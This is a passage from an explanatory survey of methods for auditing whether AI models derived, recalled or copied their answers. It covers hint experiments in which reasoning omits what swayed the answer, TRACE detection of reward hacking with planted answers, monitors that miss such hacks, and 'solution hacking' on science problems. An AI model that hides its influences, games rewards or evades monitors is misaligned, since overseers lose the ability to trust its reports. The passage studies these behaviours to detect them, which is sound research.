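The results are harder to interpret when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers given with the image by comparing them with what the same model writes without it, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy. A model that would have guessed "fracture" from the question alone may still have seen the fracture when it had the X-ray.

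A wrong image is a harder test than a blank one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses real images of the right kind that don't belong to the question, such as another patient's scan. Like the false answers planted in search results, these images keep the form of the input but change its content. The paper also describes a training method that stopped models from answering about blank images. The trained models still sometimes answered about wrong images that resembled the right ones, and they sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

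### Looking for the answer in the training text

All of these tests infer recall from behaviour. If the training text is available, an auditor can look for the source itself.

The simplest way to check for recall is to search the training data for the exact words of the answer. Finding a long and unusual sentence there is good evidence that the model could have learned it from that data, but a match with "14" is uninformative because the number is so common. An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no match doesn't rule out recall. Many developers don't disclose what they trained on, so outsiders can use only the behavioural tests.

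Influence functions provide a more useful measure by estimating how much the model's output would change if a given training document had counted for less. They estimate this change because retraining a large model without each document is impractical. In principle, the estimates could help separate recall from reasoning. If the most influential documents contain the answer, the model probably recalled it, but if they contain the same kind of calculation with other numbers, it more likely learned a method and applied it. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEBUGLM* that the estimates still require a lot of compute for large models and become unstable when training goes through several stages with different data and goals.

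An alternative is to train the model to output the source of its answers. Each training dataset gets a tag, and training includes every example twice, once in its normal form and once with a special prefix in the prompt and the tag after the answer. A developer can then add the prefix to a question to get both an answer and a tag.

Two models with 8 billion parameters named the right dataset out of five for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at 98% to 99%, even though it can't observe how the other models produced their answers. It recognises what each dataset looks like, and the datasets are easy to tell apart. For example, one contains medical questions and another contains questions about fictitious authors.

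Mo and colleagues tried to rule out the same behavior in the tagged models. They combined facts from separate training examples into new questions about the fictitious authors, and the models named the right dataset every time. This shows that the tags don't depend on the original wording. But the sample question they print includes the author's name, which alone could be enough to produce the tag.

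Mo and colleagues' test with two sources shows the problem more clearly. Each question needed facts from two separately tagged texts, and they sampled ten outputs per question. They counted a success if both correct tags appeared among the ten, apparently without a penalty for wrong ones. The models succeeded on more than 99% of the questions but answered only 30% and 21% of them correctly. A model can evidently name the texts that a question is about without using them. In Wang and colleagues' terms for traces, the tag is a link that the model declares about itself.

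The method can't be used on existing models, because the tags have to be present during training. Mo and colleagues have tested it with up to 199 tags in one dataset, and they don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make an invented answer appear to have a respectable source.

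## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but those steps may not have produced the answer. In the rainfall task, a model might write out the sum and the division that give 14. If the prompt also contains a note with the line "mean: 14", a model can take the number from the note and then write the same steps. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it can't show whether the model calculated the answer or copied it.

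A model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first word, so it can already have the answer when it starts writing its steps. This can happen when the prompt contains the answer or the problem is easy enough to solve internally. The model still writes the steps because it learned from text in which explanations come before conclusions, and because the reward in training that rewards only correct answers doesn't depend on whether the steps contributed to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the reasoning and one straight from the prompt. A model can use both at once.

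Researchers call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Some experiments test whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, and others test whether the model needed the reasoning to reach that answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic hint experiment in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added features to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a positional pattern in the example answers or a suggestion from an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

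In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hints on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

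Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models.

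| Hint | Switches to the hinted option | Disclosed, Claude judge | Disclosed, word search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

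Overall disclosure, as judged by Claude, was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the model.

The rate depends a good deal on what counts as disclosure. The two procedures differ by 43 points for the professor hint, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor as disclosure, even if the written reasoning then attributes the answer to something else.

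Some of the undisclosed cases may not involve the hint, because an answer can also change by chance between two runs. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target to option A, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance alone caused that many switches for every hint, 186 of the 650 switches in the first row would be due to chance, and the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

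A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An auditor who sees only the final answers will therefore miss most of the disclosures.

#### Cues that arrive through a tool

The newest of these experiments uses larger and more recent models and a different kind of hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models hints that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The text was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model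 had to infer it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the two channels ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also measured the share of all answers given with a cue in which the model followed the preference without recording the decision. On that measure, telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the channels by at most 7 points for any model.

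This matters for agents because they get most leaked answers through tools. However, a user's preference isn't an answer key, and some answers might have matched it anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this second problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. They also stress that they measured what the model reports in its reasoning, not whether the reasoning caused the answer.

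### Cutting the reasoning short

An evaluator can test whether a model needed its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off partway and asking for an answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023. If the answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning, they took the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned the idea into TRACE, a detector for reward hacking. It assumes that a shortcut takes less work than the task, so a model that uses one can give the rewarded answer early in its reasoning.

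1. The evaluator saves the model's full reasoning and cuts it at several points.
2. At each cut, the evaluator closes the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. On mathematics problems the model answers five times.
3. The evaluator plots the share of rewarded answers against the share of the reasoning that the model had available.
4. The TRACE score is the area under this curve.

For cuts at f₁, f₂ and so on, with success rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the area is

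sum over j of (f_{j+1} − f_j) × (r_j + r_{j+1})/2.

Here are two invented curves.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early rise | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Late rise | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.85, and the second is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275. Both models always succeed with their full reasoning, so an ordinary score wouldn't distinguish them. (This area has nothing to do with AUROC.)

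Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, assuming that the model isn't cheating yet. If it is, the threshold is too high and the detector will miss cases of cheating.

#### Results against a monitor

TRACE was tested on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. A response was labelled as hacked if it earned the reward but failed a further test, such as one that replaced the planted answer with a wrong one.

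Problem 24 was to count the irregular triangles that can be formed from the corners of a cube. In its written reasoning, the model arrived at −20, noted that this was clearly wrong, and "re-evaluated" the count as 24. The model could already give 24 when forced to answer early, though the written reasoning could pass for honest self-correction.

The baseline was a monitor model that read the full reasoning for signs of cheating. It had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. In one test, TRACE and the monitor had to identify hacked responses from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use planted answers. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only some of the training problems had a loophole, TRACE's score on mathematics still rose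 above 0.8.

The monitor did better when the model had to calculate the planted answer. If the prompt contained 3×3+3 instead of 12, the model tended to write out the calculation, and the monitor could see it. This fits a broader finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to several earlier studies.

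These loopholes are simpler than most real ones. TRACE also can't be used if the model writes no reasoning, as happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the coding task with a flawed grader. A developer who penalised high TRACE scores in training might only teach the model to delay its answer. Wang and colleagues expect this but didn't test it.

The method is unrelated to the 2026 TRACE dataset, a collection of 517 coding sessions that Deshpande and colleagues used to test judge models.

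### When the answer key is still in view

If the prompt contains the answer, a model forced to answer early can read it there. A correct early answer then shows only that the key was available, so it can't be used to judge the written steps. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters.

Qwen2.5-3B acted as a tutor and explained 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It worked under three conditions: with only the question, with a private note giving the correct answer, and with a note giving a number one higher than the correct answer. Both notes included an instruction to write as if deriving the answer from the problem.

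They cut each explanation at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and forced one answer at each cut. For explanations written with the correct key, they did this twice using identical explanation text, once with the key still in the prompt and once with the key removed, or *masked*. They also tried both prompts with no explanation.

| Key when the tutor wrote | Key during the test | Correct at 0% | Correct at 10% | Correct at 100% | Median area |
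| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% | 0.375 |
| Correct | Visible | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0.900 |
| Correct | Masked | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% | 0.375 |

The area can't exceed 0.90 here because the first cut is at 10%. An explanation that first yields the right answer at the 75% cut and still yields it at the end scores an area of 0.375.

Masking the answer key removes almost all of TRACE's apparent evidence that the tutor's explanations didn't produce its answers. In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen per hour, spends four hours outside on each of eight days, and buys eight-ounce bottles. When the key was visible, the tutor gave the right answer, 4, wherever its explanation was cut off, but it needed the full explanation to give that answer when the key was masked or had never been shown.

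Explanations written with the key still had a slightly higher mean area than those written without it, by 0.021, mostly because more of the complete explanations led to the right answer. Among the 746 problems where both explanations led to the right answer, the difference was −0.009, with an interval that included zero.

#### What the wrong key showed

The wrong key changed the tutor's answers. The tutor's accuracy was 78.2% with no key, 89.1% with the right key and 61.3% with the wrong one. Of its 387 wrong answers with the wrong key, 272 exactly matched the false number in the note. Shen and colleagues conclude that the key influenced the final answers even though it left no early sign in the explanations.

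The tutor could read off the correct key 99.8% of the time, but it followed the wrong one in only 27% of its explanations. A test with the key visible can therefore greatly overstate how often a model relies on the key. The tutor may have rejected some wrong keys because they conflicted with its own calculation, so 27% isn't the exact rate at which it relies on correct keys.

This correction affects how to interpret the original TRACE results, but it doesn't overturn them. Wang and colleagues also left the planted answers in the prompt, but models that hadn't learned to cheat couldn't answer early when given the same prompts. The disguised answer alone was therefore not enough for a model to answer early, and TRACE detected which models had learned to use it. In Shen and colleagues' test, the note stated that the number was the correct answer, so models needed no training to use it. Their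 evidence also comes from a single small model and one set of easy problems.

### Easy questions also produce early answers

A model can also answer early because the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how soon a model could give its final answer with how soon a monitor could identify that answer from the written reasoning. Its measure of the model's lead over the monitor was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the model often kept writing after it could answer, even though nobody had leaked anything to it.

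Difficulty also complicates comparisons between models. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning became more faithful as models grew to 13 billion parameters and less faithful beyond that size. A larger model may need fewer written steps for the same question. Its written reasoning is then post hoc by this test, even though the model derived the answer internally from the authorised inputs.

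A late rise also has an innocent explanation. The final part of the reasoning usually states the answer, so a model can copy it without using the steps. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave one model's partial reasoning to weaker models. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 64.4% came before that point, probably because the models could often answer from their own knowledge.

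The weaker models did much better on AIME when they could continue the reasoning instead of having to answer at once. When they continued it, 88% of the first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. The partial steps were therefore useful, although the forced answers hadn't shown it. This is good evidence about the content of the text, but it doesn't show how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

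*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in nearly every model tested, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own reasoning. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were using their reasoning. That is plausible, but some of the rise may come from passages in the reasoning that state the answer.

### Asking for an answer with no reasoning

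In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) remove all of the written reasoning (a cut at 0%) to look for answers memorized from benchmark questions in the training data. A model that has memorized an answer shouldn't need to reason. Easy questions may not need reasoning either, so their Zero-CoT Probe also tests each model on new versions of the questions that need the same steps but have different numbers.

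One original question describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book. The new version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, or 270 pages each. A model that can do the calculation internally should do equally well on both, while one that remembers "160" should do better on the original.

The experiment used two language models for mathematics, each with 7 billion parameters. Their developers had confirmed training them on the training questions from MATH and GSM8K. GSM1K was released after both models were trained. The table gives the models' accuracy when they answered without writing out any reasoning.

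| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not reported | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not reported | 18.3% |

Both models did clearly better on the questions from their training, even after rewording, and showed no such advantage on GSM1K. When they could reason normally, they did about as well on the new questions as on the originals, so the new ones weren't harder, and written reasoning had hidden the effect of memory. The result on reworded questions is useful because tests that ask a model to complete a question word for word do much worse on reworded text.

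Qwen still answered 31.3% of the renumbered MATH questions correctly without writing any steps, so a single correct answer without reasoning is weak evidence of recall. The 18-point gap shows that memory helped on the set as a whole, but not which answers the model remembered.

Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a score called *contamination confidence*. If p is the probability of a gap at least this large when there is no contamination, and p is below about 0.37, the score is

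B/(B + 1), where B = 1/(−e · p · ln p).

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.001 gives 0.98. The score starts from even odds and uses the most favourable case for contamination, so it isn't the probability that a benchmark leaked. The paper also presents the score as a measure of severity, but the gap itself is a better guide, because with enough questions even a small gap would score close to 1.

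The test is easiest to run on open models, where the evaluator can write the beginning of the answer so that the model can't reason first. On closed models, the evaluator can only ask for an answer without steps, and Lan and colleagues warn that asking may work less well on future models.

### Evidence from inside the model

All of these tests use what the model writes to infer how it reached its answer. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether a model would use a hint. The probes predicted this before the model had written any reasoning, and did so as well as a monitor that read all of the finished reasoning.

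The information a probe finds may or may not affect the answer, so *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends causal checks, such as changing the model's internal activity and observing whether the output changes.

#### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas". An *attribution graph* shows which features were active on a given prompt and how they influenced each other and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original.

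"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The paper's attribution graph, which maps how the model's internal features influence one another and the output, showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it wrote no reasoning. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a single answer can come from both a derivation and an association.

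Another example shows text written to fit an ending chosen in advance. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the second line, and altering these features changed the line's last word. Such planning appeared in about half of the poems examined.

Lindsey and colleagues also distinguish three ways a model can produce a written calculation. It can carry out the calculation, make it up, or work backwards from a hint, choosing steps that lead to the suggested answer. These roughly match a derived, a fabricated and a copied 14 in the rainfall task. Working backwards would explain the triangle problem, where the count in the reasoning abruptly changed to match the problem's number.

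These graphs give much more direct evidence than an early answer does, but only for a few cases. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those examples, the graph captures only a small part of what the model did. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of closed models don't normally have.

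#### Recording the path in the text

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tries to make the generated text carry evidence of the internal path. He built two small models for an arithmetic task with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15. Every answer has to pass through two internal states:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Belay then runs the model again on the same inputs but replaces z₂ with 12. This changes the model's internal path, making z₃ 13, but the answer is still 5 because 13 mod 8 is 5.

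Trusted software records z₂ and protects the record with a secret key. z₂ then slightly changes which words the system prefers in a short report, for example "here" or "now", without changing the report's meaning. Each report contains 24 such choices, and a detector combines eight reports to work out the recorded value.

The detector succeeded on all 128 pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a sealed one, for both models. But the models are small, with 12,648 and 546,088 parameters. The 3-billion-parameter tutor is more than 5,000 times the size of the larger one. Belay also designed the internal states himself and trained the models to use them.

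The text contains the evidence only because the surrounding software puts it there, so an auditor has to trust that software. An auditor who has the software's records could read z₂ from them directly. The signal in the words would mainly help someone who has the text but not the records.

Belay also trained three transformers, the type of network used in language models, to give only the final answer, and all three learned the task perfectly. He searched one for an intermediate state it had developed on its own, but his probes didn't find one that met his criteria, so he had nothing to record in the text.

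## Recomputing the answer and judging the derivation

Belay could replay his small models' answers because he had written the formula for every step. An auditor can do much the same when an agent calculates its answer in code and saves the inputs.

### Replaying a recorded calculation

*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a system that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The system splits a question into subquestions, records each finding with the passages that support it, and does the planned arithmetic in code. One question asked how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The system found Rosalynn Carter's date of birth (18 August 1927) and the signing date (17 September 1978), and its code returned 51.

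The model's answer, 51, does not appear in any of the three pages it had opened. The study's main measure of evidence searches the saved text for the answer, so this answer got no credit for support. Because a calculated answer might not appear in any document, a second measure replays the calculation in three stages.

1. **Match the inputs to their sources.** The software follows the calculation back to its inputs. A value given in the question needs no source, but a retrieved value has to appear in the saved text of a document that the system cited for it.
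2. **Replay the operations.** The software repeats what the record says the system did, which here means counting the completed years between two dates.
3. **Compare the results.** The replayed value has to match the graded answer, without any conversion that the record doesn't contain.

The operation in the record matters because a wrong one can still give the right answer. Subtracting 1927 from 1978 also gives 51, but only because the birthday falls before 17 September. If the signing had been in July, the subtraction would still give 51, but the right answer would be 50. Replaying a wrong operation reproduces the wrong number, so the audit covers only answers already credited as correct.

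| | FRAMES | MoNaCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 824 | 1,315 |
| Answers with a recorded calculation | 192 | 335 |
| Calculations that passed | 118 | 184 |
| Answers that gained credit | 51 | 55 |
| Supported score, text matching only | 66.1% | 0.458 |
| Supported score, with replay | 72.3% | 0.498 |

(FRAMES and MoNaCo are sets of questions that require facts from several sources. MoNaCo scores are F1 scores because many of its answers are lists.)

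The system answered 79.1% of the FRAMES questions correctly, so text matching left 13 percentage points of correct answers without support. Replay recovered 6 of those points, which means that nearly half of the correct answers that looked unsupported had been calculated.

Text matching can also accept too much. The other 67 passing calculations on FRAMES added no credit because the text match had already credited those answers. On that benchmark, text matching accepts a bare number anywhere in the saved text and passes yes/no answers, so some of that credit was probably accidental.

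In this system, a pass is fairly good evidence that the answer was actually derived from the inputs and not merely derivable from them, because the software did the calculation and logged it. A pass is weaker evidence that the inputs were right. If the system had wrongly identified the president as Ronald Reagan, it could still have found his wife's correct date of birth and calculated her age without error. A separate model checks each finding against its subquestion to catch such mistakes, but it can be wrong.

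The replay also has to use the recorded operation, because an auditor who searches for a formula afterwards will usually find one that gives the answer. Twenty numbers in a document form 190 pairs, and adding, multiplying, subtracting and dividing each pair, with the last two done in both orders, gives 1,140 results. A whole number below 100 could easily be among them by chance. Rerunning the code isn't enough on its own either, since a script that only prints 14 will print 14 again. The first stage catches that script because the 14 has no source.

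*ScientistOne* (2026) applies replay to research papers written by AI systems. Its software reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score reported in the paper. Judge models then vote on whether the code does what the paper describes, because the code can reproduce a score while using a different method.

### Right answers by the wrong route

On hard science problems, a model typically writes a page of argument instead of a logged calculation, and somebody has to judge whether the argument reaches the answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, look for what they call *solution hacking*. A solution is hacked if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that experts in the field wouldn't accept there. They ask three things about a suspected shortcut:

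- Does it replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it avoid the tested skill, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They sort the shortcuts into five kinds and a remainder.

| Kind | What the model does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | Finds six primes by testing numbers near an estimate |
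| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | Tries values in a quadratic equation |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a few cases to a general rule | Infers a formula with the golden ratio from 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | States the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle after checking 4, 6 and 8 points |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer first and verifies only that it fits | Recalls a compound and checks one figure |
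| Other | Replaces the problem, or asserts the key step | Drops a stated constraint |

Formula guessing made up 66% of the hacks in physics, and answer guessing made up 60% of those in chemistry. Hacks that involved searching were common only in mathematics, where a candidate answer is often easy to check.

#### One salt, two solutions

One of the chemistry problems asks for the identity of a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. An honest solution can start from the percentage. For every 81 grams of thallium there are 19 grams of something else. A mole of thallium weighs 204.4 grams, so the rest weighs

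204.4 × 19/81 = 47.9 grams

per mole of thallium. Thallium usually has a charge of +1 in its salts, so the negative ion has to weigh about 48 grams per unit of charge. Nitrate weighs 62 for one charge. Carbonate weighs 60 for two, which is 30 each, and sulfate weighs 96 for two, which is 48 each. Of these three, only sulfate fits, and the salt is Tl₂SO₄.

In the hacked solution, the model started with Tl₂SO₄, which it recalled from memory. It calculated that thallium makes up 408.8/504.8 of the mass, or 81%, and stopped without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

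Both solutions end with the same formula and contain correct arithmetic. They differ in whether the solver derived the candidate from the percentage and in how many alternatives the solver ruled out. Even the honest solution doesn't fully prove its answer, because hydrogen phosphate also weighs 96 and has two charges. Ruling it out requires another clue or a fixed list of candidates.

### How well the judge works

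The judge is a panel of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They read the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and a solution counts as a hack if at least two of them call it one. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, both of the others have to call it a hack.

To validate the panel, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one expert per solution. They found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions. The panel's labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time, a modest result, since labelling every solution honest would have matched about 65% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the hacks the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered honest.

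An earlier version of the judge made some of the misses because it checked whether the text read like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have shown by exhaustive testing that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

Ren and colleagues conclude that all their reported rates are lower bounds. This doesn't follow for every model. If h is the true share of hacks and the error rates above hold, the panel flags a share of

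0.61h + 0.17(1 − h),

which is smaller than h only if h is above about 30%. At a true rate of 20%, the panel would flag 26%. The error rates may well be different outside the validation sample, which deliberately included many suspicious solutions. A separate estimate that allows for this sampling does put the true rates above the flagged ones in all three subjects, but it covers only the three strongest models in the original group and relies on the earlier judge.

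With that caveat, the panel classed between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of correct answers as hacked. The other nine models fell between 11% and 29%. The two extremes need some care. Gemini is on the panel, so its solutions needed two votes out of two to be classed as hacked. GPT-4.1 got only about one problem in ten right, so its 44.1% describes roughly 30 answers.

Hacking was also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. The low rate on textbook problems shows that the panel doesn't flag everything.

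### Telling models not to take shortcuts

The standard prompt asked only for a step-by-step solution. Like the Cybench agents that searched for write-ups, the models hadn't been told what not to do. Ren and colleagues therefore tried four stricter prompts, which also let the models say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. They ran each prompt with the three panel models on hard problems, producing 1,008 solutions per prompt.

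| Prompt | Correct | Correct and not hacked | All hacks | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Grading rule, with justified search allowed | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Commit to a method first | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

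Under the first three new prompts, the share of correct, unhacked answers barely changed. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the models couldn't have derived the answers they had been reaching by shortcuts. That is reasonable for the hardest problems, but on competition mathematics this share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the second new prompt, so the models had used shortcuts on some problems they could have solved without them.

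The last prompt was too strict. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those points came from answers that would have passed as honest work. In physics, where few of the correct answers were hacked to begin with, it mostly made models give up on problems they could solve.

The same experts' labels shaped both the prompts and the judge. A model that follows these prompts may reason better, or it may only write text that looks more like a derivation, and the panel can't fully distinguish the two. The panel should also pass a solution in which the model recalled the answer and then composed a sound argument for it.

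### When search is a proper method

One of the study's main examples of hacking is disputable. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until a product equaled N.

Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it replaces the intended number-theoretic derivation and only verifies that the candidate has the right product. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes that multiply to N must be the correct ones. The model started from the authorised inputs and took only valid steps, so it did derive the answer, but by a method that the examiner hadn't wanted to test.

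The correct answer for the tour of 1,038 points, however, was a guess, because checking a formula on 4, 6 and 8 points doesn't show that it holds at 1,038. The thallium solution was also a guess, because one matching percentage doesn't exclude other salts. Neither check rules out every other answer, as the check on the primes does. Ren and colleagues' own guidelines come close to this test. They allow testing candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, and they also allow exhaustive enumeration.

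Much of science and mathematics works by searching and then checking. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, describes open problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check by computer. Nobody would mark a solver down for finding such an object by search. But Epoch AI moved away from this format in its newer set of problems, because most open questions ask for a proof of a general statement and because the checking programs accepted some wrong solutions and rejected some correct ones.

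An evaluator therefore has to decide what a score should measure. The six primes should count if it measures whether a model can find correct answers by valid means, but not if it measures whether the model knows some number theory. In the second case, the problem should probably use a larger number or forbid the search. Ren and colleagues' corrected score drops all hacked answers, so it treats solutions that prove nothing the same as solutions that prove the answer by an unwanted method.

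### A second solver

Another way to judge an answer is to have a different solver work the problem without seeing the first solution. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, uses this check while its problems are being written. The solver receives only the problem statement, and reviewers then compare its attempt with the reference solution, accepting other valid methods. If the two disagree, the reviewers have to find out whether the solver made a mistake, the wording is ambiguous or the reference is wrong. If they change the statement, they order a new blind attempt.

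This helps find defective problems, which are not rare. Experts in Ren and colleagues' study found that about 3% of the problems they sampled had a wrong reference answer or conditions that nothing could satisfy.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier prompt called "Blind Re-Derive", which is only partly blind because it hides the first model's derivation but includes its answer. The second model is supposed to solve the problem from scratch and then compare its answer with the first model's. But a model that can see an answer may work towards it, as the tutor did in some of its explanations when its private note contained a wrong number. It would be safer to hide the answer as well and let software compare the two results.

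*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for physics calculations, gives its verifiers separate instructions and their own computational tools so they can recalculate quantities without relying on the solver's code. The system withholds the answer until a verifier approves the whole solution. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer can overlook a defect just as the solver did.

Agreement between solvers is also weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes, as several models did on AGORA's growth-rate question. Two models can also recall the same published answer, so the provenance of the second answer is as doubtful as that of the first.

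If a second solver works out the answer from the inputs, that shows only that the answer can be derived. The first model may still have copied it. To cast doubt on the first model's account, the second solver would have to show that the inputs don't determine the answer. Failing to find the answer isn't enough, because the second solver may be less able than the first model.

### Formal proofs

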